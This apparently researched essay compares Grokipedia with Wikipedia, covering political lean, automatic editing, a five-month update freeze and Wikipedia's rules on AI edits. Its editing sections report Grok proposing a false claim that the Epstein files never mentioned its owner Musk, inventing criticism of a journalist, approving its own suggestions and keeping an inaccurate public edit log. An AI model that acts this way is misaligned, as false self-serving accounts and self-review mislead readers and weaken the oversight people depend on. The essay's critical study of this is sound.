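In February, 89% of the Republican biographies had shifted right, by an average of 0.126. Among the Democrats, 53% had shifted right, and the average shift was almost exactly zero. This looks like favouritism towards Republicans. But 1,022 of the politicians in the November sample had served in Congress, and for them Koch and Posztos could use a standard score of how liberal or conservative their votes had been, from about −1 to 1. The shift depended on that score:

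shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The formula gives a shift to the right of about 0.20 for a strong conservative with a voting score of 0.6, and a shift to the left of about 0.07 for a strong liberal with a score of −0.6. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so lean moved left for the more liberal Democrats and right for the more moderate ones, and these shifts roughly cancelled out. Koch and Posztos describe this as stretching the political spectrum. Lean rose about twice as steeply with the voting score on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia (0.437 against 0.210).

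The 0.067 at the start of the formula means that a politician exactly in the middle would still move right. So there was some overall tilt in addition to the stretching, although the stretching accounts for most of the difference between a strong liberal and a strong conservative.

A bias in the classifier against one party would mostly cancel out, because the shift compares two articles about the same person. A more serious weakness is that the classifier cannot distinguish between taking a politician's side and describing the politician's positions. Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, signed a bill prohibiting abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detected. The classifier put the probability that the author of that sentence supports conservatives at nearly zero. Grokipedia's sentence reports the same event but begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability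 was almost 1. "Pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself, so the sentence leans slightly towards DeWine. But the phrase also describes his views, and it is far from proof that the author shares them.

If Grokipedia includes more about politicians' beliefs, its articles on conservatives will sound more conservative and its articles on liberals more liberal, even if the writing favors neither side. Koch and Posztos found a similar ratio among the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's, so length is an unlikely explanation. But two articles of equal length can devote different amounts of space to a politician's beliefs. People would have to label individual sentences to tell whether they describe those beliefs or support them.

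Another check counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress instead of using the classifier. These phrases were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but the same was not true of biographies of Democrats. This supports the idea that Grok's language varies with its subject, though a phrase count, like the classifier, does not distinguish quotations from endorsements.

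The two studies of politicians are compatible. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found that Grokipedia favoured the economic right across many countries, and Koch and Posztos's formula also shows most politicians moving right if they started near the middle or to the right of it. The studies differ on the left, where the judges found Grokipedia harsher than Wikipedia towards social liberals, while the classifier found that the most liberal Americans sounded more liberal on Grokipedia. Both can be true of the same article, because a phrase like "a radical champion of progressive causes" might score as liberal in a sentence-by-sentence test and still strike a judge as hostile.

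### The case for Grokipedia

Musk wrote at the launch that, in his opinion, even version 0.1 of Grokipedia was better than Wikipedia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils Grokipedia, an AI-Built Alternative to Wikipedia*. If Wikipedia leans left, correcting it should move it to the right, so a rightward shift is not in itself a fault. Some of the evidence fits this argument.

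*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on abortion, cannabis legalisation, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias averaged left of the midpoint, but Grokipedia's were further right than Wikipedia's on all six topics. Grokipedia averaged about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control, slightly right of the midpoint. On the other four topics, its articles were still left of the midpoint but closer to it than Wikipedia's.

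By this measure, Grokipedia often moved in the direction Musk wanted without going far past the centre. But an article at the midpoint of newspaper opinion can still fail to give views due weight. An article on climate change, for example, could reach 0.5 by giving sceptics more space than their support among scientists justifies. An average near the middle can also come from a mixture of slanted sentences rather than from neutral ones, and on four topics Grokipedia's sentences were more clearly split between the left and right ends of the scale.

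The classifier also sometimes labels factual statements as politically slanted. It gave a left-leaning label to a sentence about the number of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School and the calls for federal action that followed, and a right-leaning label to one about a Czech constitutional amendment on self-defence. Both sentences could belong in a neutral article on gun control. With only six articles from each encyclopedia, the results may also depend on the choice of topics.

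A larger comparison, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), examined the news outlets cited in 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles and their Grokipedia versions. It scored each outlet from −1 (left) to 1 (right), then averaged the scores for each article, weighted by how often the article linked to each outlet. In the Grokipedia articles that differed most from Wikipedia's, the cited outlets had shifted right, especially on history and religion. Overall, though, both encyclopedias still drew on left-leaning outlets (Trinity College Dublin, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*, 2026). This is again consistent with Grokipedia partly correcting a left lean in Wikipedia. But an article may cite an outlet to criticise it, and an outlet's general politics may not affect the particular report cited.

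Individual articles provide more direct evidence of added balance. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about his own career. Wikipedia's was accurate and concise but contained no criticism of his work, while Grokipedia's included a section on criticisms and controversies. Adair found 32 errors in the Grokipedia article and disliked the writing, but he still concluded that Grok could supply balance and context that Wikipedia often lacks. He is credible on this point because the added section was unflattering to him.

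The same kind of addition can also create a slant. Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, said his time as director of public prosecutions had drawn criticism over low prosecution rates for child sexual exploitation. The introduction to its article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentioned a backlash to her calling Israel a "racist state". Whether an article gives such criticism due weight depends on the sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis chose these two articles because they differed greatly from Wikipedia's, so they do not show what is typical.

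Hadad and colleagues had a language model label the sentences in the introductions to 374 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles. Most pairs had similar proportions of praise and controversy. But Grokipedia's introductions on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Marjorie Taylor Greene contained more praise and less about controversies. If the missing controversies were prominent in reliable sources, removing them made these articles less neutral by Wikipedia's standard.

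### Model editing or the owner's choices?

Before the launch, Yasseri (2025, *Grokipedia*) agreed with Musk that Wikipedia is biased but predicted that an AI-written alternative would be no better. One reason to expect this is that any model's writing has its own slant. However, the changes moved the text to the right, which most models would not do by default. GPT-4o's historical summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, and most leading models lean left in political tests. xAI's choices about Grok's training, instructions and sources therefore probably caused at least part of the shift.

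Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI used different prompts for the articles with and without the footer, partly because only those with the footer displayed a log of Grok's changes to Wikipedia's text. If so, xAI may have selected the controversial articles for freer rewriting, either by hand or with a rule. The instruction to add context could also explain much of the extra length, although models tend to add text even when they aren't asked to.

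Koch and Posztos also tested a cruder form of owner influence, whether Grokipedia favoured politicians backed by Musk's political organisation, America PAC. The PAC had spent at least $100,000 on the race of each of 27 Republicans in their sample. Their biographies had shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races that the PAC had not funded. The difference was well within the margin of error. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small bias, though not a large one. It is also weak evidence on whether Musk's general views affected the encyclopedia, because those could have changed the articles on both groups.

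The stretching of the spectrum is easier to explain by the model's behaviour than by its owner's politics, because an owner who wanted to help conservatives would have no reason to make the most liberal Democrats sound more liberal. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. A model that researches a senator online will find the senator's own website and speeches, and it may adopt their wording without attributing it. Koch and Posztos could not tell whether other models would do the same.

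Grok's assessment of its own encyclopedia does not establish what caused the slant. Grok may have detected a slant that its instructions had produced, but models can also identify the most neutral of several texts and still favour a slanted one. A direct experiment would have Grok and several other models edit the same Wikipedia articles, once under Musk's instruction to "add, modify and delete" and once under a request to follow Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy. If every model widened the articles' political spread under both instructions, the cause would be model editing in general. If only Grok moved the articles to the right, the cause would be its training. If the shift appeared only under Musk's instruction, the cause would be that instruction.

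## Grokipedia: did automatic editing keep it current and correct?

Grok writes Grokipedia's articles and edits them after publication. This could make the encyclopedia more current than one that depends on volunteers, because a model can handle a correction within minutes at any hour. But Grokipedia stopped updating in late April 2026 and didn't resume until late September.

An automatic editor can accept a false update, miss a true one, or keep an unreliable record of what it changed. Researchers have clearly documented missed updates and an unreliable record at Grokipedia. There is less evidence on how often Grok accepts false updates, although Grokipedia's articles contain many false statements.

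### How a suggestion becomes an edit

Suppose a Grokipedia article still called Nora Pell the deputy mayor of Carrowby after she became mayor. A reader could not change the text directly, but could highlight the words and submit a correction through a form. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes what should happen next. The suggestion joins a public queue with the label "in review". Grok reads it and marks it "approved" or "rejected", and an approved change is marked "implemented" when it goes into the article. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions.

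Readers used the form from the start. Hadad and colleagues downloaded 13,116 suggestions from the first four weeks, along with Grok's feedback. The suggestions came from 4,506 authors and covered 4,730 pages. Only 104 in total dated from between 4 and 13 November 2025, while the other days averaged nearly 700 a day. Suggestions had almost stopped once before, soon after the launch, though the data does not show why.

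In the first few months, half of all suggestions received a decision within about three minutes, according to data from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. A model could look up a newspaper report in that time, but the speed does not show whether Grok did so.

### Grok reviews its own suggestions

Grok can also submit suggestions itself, which it reviews in the same way as readers' suggestions. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, a Tow Center analysis published by CJR in February 2026, found that Grok's suggestions had risen sharply in December and now made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Grok made a smaller share of the suggestions, 57.8%, in DiResta and Robertson's later sample, which also covers months when Grok had stopped making them.

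The Tow Center's most worrying example concerns Grokipedia's article on Musk, Grok's owner. On 30 January 2026, the US government released a new batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Musk's name appeared in it several times. The next day, Grok suggested adding to the article the false claim that the files had never mentioned him. CJR did not report whether Grok then accepted the suggestion, so the claim may never have appeared on Grokipedia.

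In another case, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters because of what she called his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". Grok proposed adding this true information to her article, then rejected its own suggestion because it was a minor personal conflict that would distract from more notable events. An editor applying Wikipedia's due weight rule might well have made the same decision. Not every rejected fact is a missed update, because some true facts are too unimportant to include.

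Grok rejected about a third of its own suggestions, so the review has some effect. But a review by the same model is a weak check on facts. If Grok proposes a false statement because it misread a source or recalled something incorrectly, it may repeat the mistake when it reviews the statement. In the Ocasio-Cortez case, Grok questioned the addition's importance, not its accuracy.

The acceptance rate does not measure how accurate the decisions were. Suppose 80 of 100 suggestions are true and 20 are false. A reviewer who accepts 70 true ones and no false ones has a 70% acceptance rate, and so does a reviewer who accepts 50 true ones and all 20 false ones. To tell these reviewers apart, somebody would have to check a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions against reliable sources, and no published study appears to have done this for Grokipedia.

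Grok's decisions seem to have depended partly on how people worded their requests. In *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, an article for The Verge, Hart describes a suggestion that Grok rejected as unnecessary. Grok then accepted a similar request with different wording and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary. Someone who wanted to insert a false or slanted claim could keep rewording the request until Grok accepted it.

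Users can also persuade Grok to remove false claims. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) examined the article about his career as a *New York Times* reporter. The basic biography was accurate, but Grok had invented criticism of him, with episodes that never happened and articles that do not exist. Savage blamed an instruction to present a conservative viewpoint, which he thought had pushed Grok to find something to criticise. A few days later, in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, he reported that an experiment proposed by a reader had got Grok to remove most of the false claims. The correction depended on the subject of the article noticing the errors and on somebody working out how to persuade Grok to remove them.

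### The five-month freeze

DiResta and Robertson discovered the freeze when they noticed suggestions that had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a simple, well-documented fact that was missing from Grokipedia's article on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The company had begun selling shares to the public on 12 June 2026. Other readers had already suggested the same addition, some the day after the listing, and those suggestions were still pending too.

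DiResta and Robertson then looked for any part of the site that was still changing. Grokipedia does not publish a ranking of its most popular articles, but its search box lists the most-viewed titles that contain a given word. They entered the 10,000 most common title words and found more than 300,000 pages. They analysed 34,519 pages that had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggested edits in total. None had a decision dated within the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, for example, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April, and every later suggestion was still in review. The article on a second-division football club had stalled just as the largest political articles had, so the subject matter could not explain the delay.

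Although the queue did not change, Grok might still have been editing articles without logging the edits. To test this, the researchers compared copies of about 480 Grokipedia pages saved before and after 24 April by the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The body text was the same in every pair. If Grok had changed even 1% of all articles, a random sample of 480 would have less than a 1% chance of containing no changed articles (0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.008). The archived pages were not a random sample, and some of the later copies may date from soon after the freeze began. Still, together with the missing share listing, the comparison makes it very unlikely that Grok was still updating the site on any scale.

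DiResta and Robertson also argue that a flood of spam did not cause the freeze. In the log, 97% of suggestions were tagged as updates to information, and the system approved or implemented 76.5% of these before the freeze. The tag is weak evidence by itself, because false claims can have it too. Grok's suggestion about Musk and the Epstein files was also an update to information in this sense. The approval rate is better evidence that the queue was working normally, though it includes Grok's approvals of its own suggestions.

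Grok's automated accounts stopped submitting suggestions between March and mid-April, and decisions on suggestions stopped around 24 April. People continued to submit about 216 suggestions a week on the sampled pages. By August, 13,002 suggestions were pending. At 216 a week, only about 3,000 would have arrived since decisions stopped, so either most of the backlog was older or the two figures cover different pages.

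Thirteen unpaid contributors had made 42.6% of all the human suggestions, and the most active had submitted more than 8,000 corrections to about 4,000 pages. In mid-June, one frequent contributor complained that reviews had been stuck for over 50 days, and said that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reported that xAI had not explained the halt publicly or responded to questions from The Verge. xAI may therefore have paused updates deliberately, abandoned the project or left a fault unrepaired.

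While Grokipedia was frozen, its articles went out of date but gained no unsupported content, as with the program in the FRUIT benchmark that copied the old article unchanged. A test that checked only for false additions would not have detected the freeze. A person in Savage's position also could not have had a false claim removed during those months.

The outdated articles could mislead even people who never visited the site, because AI systems cite Grokipedia in their answers. According to figures that DiResta and Robertson cite, Grokipedia had about 6.7 million visits in June 2026. An analysis published in March found about 356,000 citations to it in AI answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations to Wikipedia.

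### Accepted edits that became "rejected"

The public log was unreliable even before the freeze. On about 14 March, Grok seems to have rewritten a large part of the encyclopedia. Each suggestion was attached to the words its author had highlighted, and the rewrite changed many of those words. When the software could no longer find the highlighted words for a suggestion that Grok had accepted, it relabelled the suggestion "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found".

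In the Pell example, a reader might highlight "the deputy mayor of Carrowby" and suggest "the mayor of Carrowby". Grok approves the edit and applies it. A later rewrite changes the sentence to "Pell, who leads Carrowby's council", and the log then lists the suggestion as rejected, although the article still reflects it.

DiResta and Robertson found real cases by comparing the live log with the Tow Center's older copy. In the copy, all ten launch-week suggestions for the article on Prunella Scales, a British actress, were marked approved. On the live site, nine of them appeared as rejected, though their content seemed to be in the article.

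A wrong label does not make the article wrong, but it misleads contributors about whether Grok used their work. It could also make an approval rate calculated from the live log too low. This might affect the 76.5% figure, if DiResta and Robertson calculated it from the current labels. The error message helps identify the affected suggestions, but readers still have to check the article to see whether it includes the change.

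Grokipedia's live feed of edits across the whole site, which the Tow Center had used to collect its data, also disappeared for a time. An archived copy from 12 January shows the feed working, and one from 5 March shows an error page. Without the feed, outsiders had to collect the logs page by page, which may help explain why three months passed before anyone documented the freeze.

### What resumed in September

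Grok began reviewing articles again in late September 2026. On 30 September, Монахова wrote in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, a report for a Russian business site, that updates had resumed and Grok had already checked the articles on Barack Obama and Elon Musk. The next day, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology report, described a new version of the site. Grokipedia was accepting edits again, its homepage showed recent changes, and a redesigned live page displayed more of them at once. The articles' style had changed little.

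The new live page restores some of what outsiders had lost, but it does not show how much of the five-month gap Grok has filled. The articles on Obama and Musk are among the most widely read of the site's roughly six million, so they would probably be among the first to be updated. A minor politician's article could still be out of date. The Tow Center found that Grok's own suggestions seemed to draw on daily news and trending topics on X, Musk's social network, where a new small-town mayor would rarely appear.

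Adair wrote on 2 November that Grokipedia's articles were "often out of date". This is the most recent published assessment, but it is a general judgement, not a count. Researchers could measure the problem better by listing dated events from the months of the freeze, such as deaths, elections and company listings, and checking how many of the relevant Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles now include them. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that Grok is updating articles again and that many of them are still out of date.

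### What caused the errors in Adair's articles

Adair also checked the two Grokipedia articles supposedly about him, both labeled "fact-checked by Grok." The label also gives the number of weeks since the check, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. Readers can tell from this that an article may be old, but the label doesn't guarantee that Grok found the mistakes.

Grokipedia's article on Adair the journalist had 32 errors in about 5,600 words, or one for every 175 words. At that rate, his 700-word Wikipedia biography would have four errors, but he found none, so Grokipedia's extra length does not fully explain the difference. Since Grok had borrowed heavily from the Wikipedia version, most of the errors were probably in what it had added or rewritten. An earlier PolitiFact check also found that Grokipedia's information and sourcing were error-prone where its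 articles differed from Wikipedia's.

Adair's articles and some other people's show at least four causes of error:

- Grok invented some details. Adair put only seven of his 32 errors in this category, including an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact began by checking statements in a race for mayor of Tampa.
- Grok confused two people. Adair's other article merged him with Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. In this version of his life, he managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 before founding PolitiFact. It contained so many errors that he could not count them.
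- Grok relied on an outdated source. Harrison, in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, reports that the article on the Wikipedia editor Steven Pruitt gave a job he had left more than a year earlier. His LinkedIn profile still listed it, because he had not updated it.
- Grok relied on a source that was wrong. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, traced several inaccuracies in his own article to bad sources, and concluded that Grok lacked the judgement to question a source when others contradicted it.

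These causes call for different checks. A reviewer who looked for a source for the Manhattan College award would catch that error, because there is none. For the baseball career, the reviewer would find real records showing that a Bill Adair managed the White Sox, and would have to notice that they are about somebody else. Pruitt's profile is about the right person and was once accurate, so the reviewer would need its date or a newer source. The reviewer could catch the kind of error Sanger found only by comparing the text with better sources.

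More frequent editing would not fix most of these problems. If Grok checked Pruitt's article every day against the same LinkedIn profile, the article would still name the wrong employer, despite its recent check date. The invented award would also stay until Grok looked for evidence of it, found none, and removed it.

### Facts that Wikipedia lacked

Adair said he would give Grok a D as a student in one of his writing courses. Its article about him explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gave his academic title four times. He still argues that Wikipedia's editors, who are overworked and debating how to use AI, could learn from Grok. His Wikipedia biography dwells on trivial events in his career and underemphasizes more important ones, while Grok searched obscure parts of the internet and found details that Wikipedia's volunteers had missed.

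This is an argument for using a model to find material, which is a separate job from deciding what to publish. An error count like Adair's measures only the second job, because it leaves out true and useful additions. To judge the first, it would help to know how many of Grok's additions to his biography were accurate, important and missing from Wikipedia. If there were many, a human editor could use the Grokipedia article as a list of leads and check each one before adding it. The editor would still need to know the subject well enough to reject false claims, such as the one that Adair hit 20 home runs in a season for the Montgomery Rebels.

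## Wikipedia's limits on AI edits and its tools for human checking

Adair's idea of using a model's article as a list of leads is close to what English Wikipedia now permits. Editors may ask a language model to find sources or point out gaps, but since March 2026 they may not use one to write or rewrite articles, with two narrow exceptions. The ban covers most neutralising and updating edits, including good ones.

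### What the March 2026 rule allows

An earlier, much narrower rule became a guideline on 24 November 2025. Under it, people should not use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but an editor could still paste AI text into an existing article. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors saw this rule as a placeholder.

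On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a ban on using models to generate or rewrite article content. More than 40 people took part in the discussion, and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The ban was still in force on 22 October, when IBTimes UK published *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

The first exception covers editors' own writing. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models originally let editors accept a model's "refinements" to their own text if they reviewed the changes and the model added no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published a week after the vote, quotes a tighter version that allows only "basic copyedits". Both versions warn that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the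 text. GPT-4 often went beyond the request in this way when it neutralised Wikipedia sentences.

The second exception is for translating articles from other language editions. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires someone skilled in both languages to review the text. Wikipedia also requires a citation to a reliable source for each claim that someone is likely to challenge. A translator can keep a raw machine translation as a draft but must tag it as needing review.

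The table applies these rules to the invented article on Nora Pell.

| What the editor does | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Pastes in a model's neutral rewrite of another editor's paragraph | No |
| Pastes in a model's new sentence saying that Pell is now mayor | No |
| Accepts a model's grammar correction to the editor's own sentence | Yes, after reviewing it |
| Publishes a model's translation of a French article about Pell | Yes, if the editor knows both languages and has checked it |
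| Asks a model which words sound biased, then rewrites the sentence unaided | Yes |
| Asks a model for recent news about Pell, then reads the report and writes the update | Yes |

German Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour. The exceptions include translation, error detection and research, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

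### Arguments over the ban

The guideline's stated reason is that AI-written text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies. Workload was another reason. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that administrators were receiving more and more reports about language models and "editors were being overwhelmed".

Wikipedia's essay on large language models, an advice page, describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others do not have to clean up after them. A chatbot breaks this contract because it can produce a page of text in seconds, while a volunteer may need hours to compare the page with its sources. Fluent writing is also no longer a rough sign that a contributor knows the subject.

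The main objection to the ban is that it depends on who made an edit. If a model deletes "reckless" from another editor's paragraph and changes nothing else, the result is identical to a good human edit, but the guideline forbids it. The ban also applies equally to experienced editors and newcomers. In the interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia*, experienced editors used models to take on more kinds of work, and other editors generally responded well. Newcomers had to judge the model's output before they had learned how, and other editors often rejected their contributions. An exception for experienced editors would keep more of the benefit of using models, though Wikipedia would have to decide who qualifies.

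The ban is also hard to enforce, especially for small edits. Quaremba and colleagues tested 12 AI-text detectors on realistic Wikipedia tasks, including neutralising biased sentences. Average accuracy was 10–40% lower than on earlier tests, which mostly used whole texts that a model had written from a simple prompt. A neutralised sentence keeps most of its human wording, so a detector has little evidence to use. Because some human editors write like language models, style alone is not enough to justify sanctions under the guideline. The ban probably deters people who read the rules and gives editors a quick reason to remove obvious chatbot text. It is unlikely to catch careful editors who accept a few of a model's suggestions, but their edits are also the least likely to need correcting.

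### Do the cited sources support AI-written text?

The best evidence comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that runs Wikipedia-writing programmes for students and academics and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes a review of the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022. Staff ran all of them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178, or about 6%, all created after ChatGPT launched. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

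They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12) had any. More than two-thirds (roughly 120 or more) failed verification. A typical sentence in these articles was plausible and cited a real, relevant source, but the source did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. A program that only checked whether the sources existed would therefore have missed most of the bad articles.

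Wiki Education did not report how often the 2,900 unflagged articles failed the same check. Since students also make citation mistakes without AI, we cannot tell from the review how much worse the AI text was. The flagged articles may also have been unusually bad, because a student who rewrote each of a chatbot's sentences using the cited source would be less likely to trigger the detector. Still, ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain an article in which almost none of the citations support the sentences they are attached to.

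The two-thirds figure applies to new articles, for which a chatbot may write a sentence first and then attach a source that looks suitable. It may not apply to factual updating, where the user supplies the source. A model given the newspaper report on Pell should be less likely to guess its contents, though the old FRUIT results show that models can still add unsupported claims.

From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and emailed people whose text it flagged. That term, 5% of participants had AI alerts for live articles, compared with the 25% staff had expected from the earlier trend. The emails and training probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and some participants may have learned to avoid detection. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, according to its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia*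 (July 2026).

Staff remove flagged text from the live article and ask the participant who added it to verify each claim by quoting the passage that supports it. If the participant can do so, the text can go back. This check would work equally well on human writing, and it shifts the work of verification from the reviewer to the participant.

Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports on a September panel discussion. Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a particular claim to a particular source. An art historian on the panel said that every flagged text in his courses had failed verification in some way. These are experienced observers' impressions, not a new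 count, and nobody on the panel said which models the students had used. Pangram's chief executive was also on the panel, and the company gives Wiki Education free access to its detector, which is a reason for some caution about their praise of it. This connection matters less for the 2025 review, because staff compared the articles with the sources themselves.

### Translations

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes serious errors in AI-assisted translations by people working with an organisation called OKA. These errors occurred even though a translator starts with a finished article and its citations, which might seem to make translation a safer use of a model. Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences added without citations or explanation. In the article on the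 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material.

Lebleu chose the first few articles to avoid cherry-picking, but the sample was too small to give an error rate. The case still shows why the translation rule requires more than language skills. A reviewer who compared only the French and English sentences would notice an added paragraph but might miss that a footnote now cited the wrong book.

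Korean Wikipedia has gone further in using models, with more control over how editors do so. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, studied WikiVault, a tool that a Korean editor built mainly for translating English articles. WikiVault first looks up the Korean versions of the article's links and templates, then has a model translate the text. The editor corrects the result and publishes it, and the software tags the edit so that others can find it. WikiVault can also draft short new articles from web sources, which English Wikipedia's rule would forbid.

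During WikiVault's first ten months, only 55 people used it, most of them experienced editors. They produced 11.1% of Korean Wikipedia's new articles and 27.0% of all added content. Their articles were longer than others and attracted a meaningful number of readers. However, the tool also increased editors' reviewing work. When new text began to arrive faster than the community could check it, editors organised extra reviews and eventually limited the tool's use.

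Song and colleagues also found that the translations carried over English Wikipedia's editorial judgements along with its facts, including judgements about due weight. If an English article gives four paragraphs to the shopkeepers' complaints and one line to the retail survey, an accurate translation will too, even if Korean sources balance the two differently.

### Tone Check: a warning about wording

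*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes the priorities of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. These include using AI to support the volunteers who patrol new edits and giving editors more time for judgement and discussion. Several tools follow this approach by having a model find possible problems and a person decide whether they are real and what to do about them.

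The Foundation's Tone Check uses a model to detect promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording while someone adds text to an article. If the model detects any, the editing window displays a prompt to reconsider the tone, and the writer can revise the passage or keep it. The model does not supply a replacement, so it cannot add a hedge or change a fact, as GPT-4 sometimes did.

Promotional wording should be one of the easier kinds of bias for a model to detect, since the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test were best at detecting loaded words. But those models also flagged some correctly attributed opinions. A newcomer may delete a properly attributed review because the software flagged it, whereas an experienced editor can dismiss the warning. Judging such a tool would therefore require knowing how often experienced editors agreed with its warnings, as well as how often writers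 acted on them.

A tone warning also helps people who want to promote something. Ross told the Wiki Education panel that writing advertising in an encyclopedic tone used to take effort, and that AI has removed this barrier. If a company's publicist changes "the leading clinic" to "a clinic" but still leaves out a lawsuit, the article will look more neutral without becoming much fairer. The patrolling editor will also no longer see the word that might have prompted a closer look.

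### Finding contradictions between articles

Comparing articles can sometimes expose outdated statements. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE to find disagreements between articles. In one case, an article said that the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article gave the date as 1492, the year he was born.

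CLAIRE starts with a single factual statement and searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it. It can search again based on what it finds, check whether two people with the same name are different people, and explain a technical term that affects the comparison. It then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent. A browser extension highlights suspicious statements on the page, with an explanation and links to the conflicting passages.

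Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia, a precision of 52%. The confirmed cases make up 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The 3.3% figure is a minimum, because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

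They also built a harder test from facts for which an initial search had found a possible contradiction. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of these facts correctly, compared with 59.0% for calling every fact consistent. It gave a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one 75.1% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. These results used GPT-4o, so a current model might do better.

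Many of the false alarms came from missing context. CLAIRE confused people with the same name and treated rounded numbers as conflicts. It sometimes compared statements about different years, which could both be true, and sometimes mistook a difference of opinion for a factual contradiction. The last error could be particularly harmful to neutrality, because a good article should report opposing views, such as the shop owners' view of the closure and the view in the county audit.

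Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the CLAIRE extension and 30 minutes on another article without it, where they could use search engines and chatbots instead. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the editors would probably find fewer in a typical article, with or without the tool.

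Once a contradiction is confirmed, the editor still has to find out which statement is wrong. If the article on Mill Street gives 43 shops and the one on Carrowby gives 38, the newer number, 43, may be right or may be a typing mistake, so the editor has to check the council's report. If both articles still give 38, CLAIRE finds no contradiction, even if that number is out of date.

### Agents that look for news

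Detecting that kind of stale content requires information from outside Wikipedia. In *WINELL*, Reddy, Dixit and colleagues (2025) use a system of several language-model agents to do this. The system first determines what kind of information belongs in each section of an article. Its agents then search the web repeatedly, collect the results and select the facts that are new and important enough to include. Finally, a model trained on past Wikipedia edits proposes a specific change to the text.

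An editor reviewing the proposal still has to verify it, decide whether the fact belongs in the article, and look for older sentences that the fact contradicts. Reviewing proposals does not reveal news that the agents never find, and an accuracy rate calculated only from the proposals would not count these omissions.

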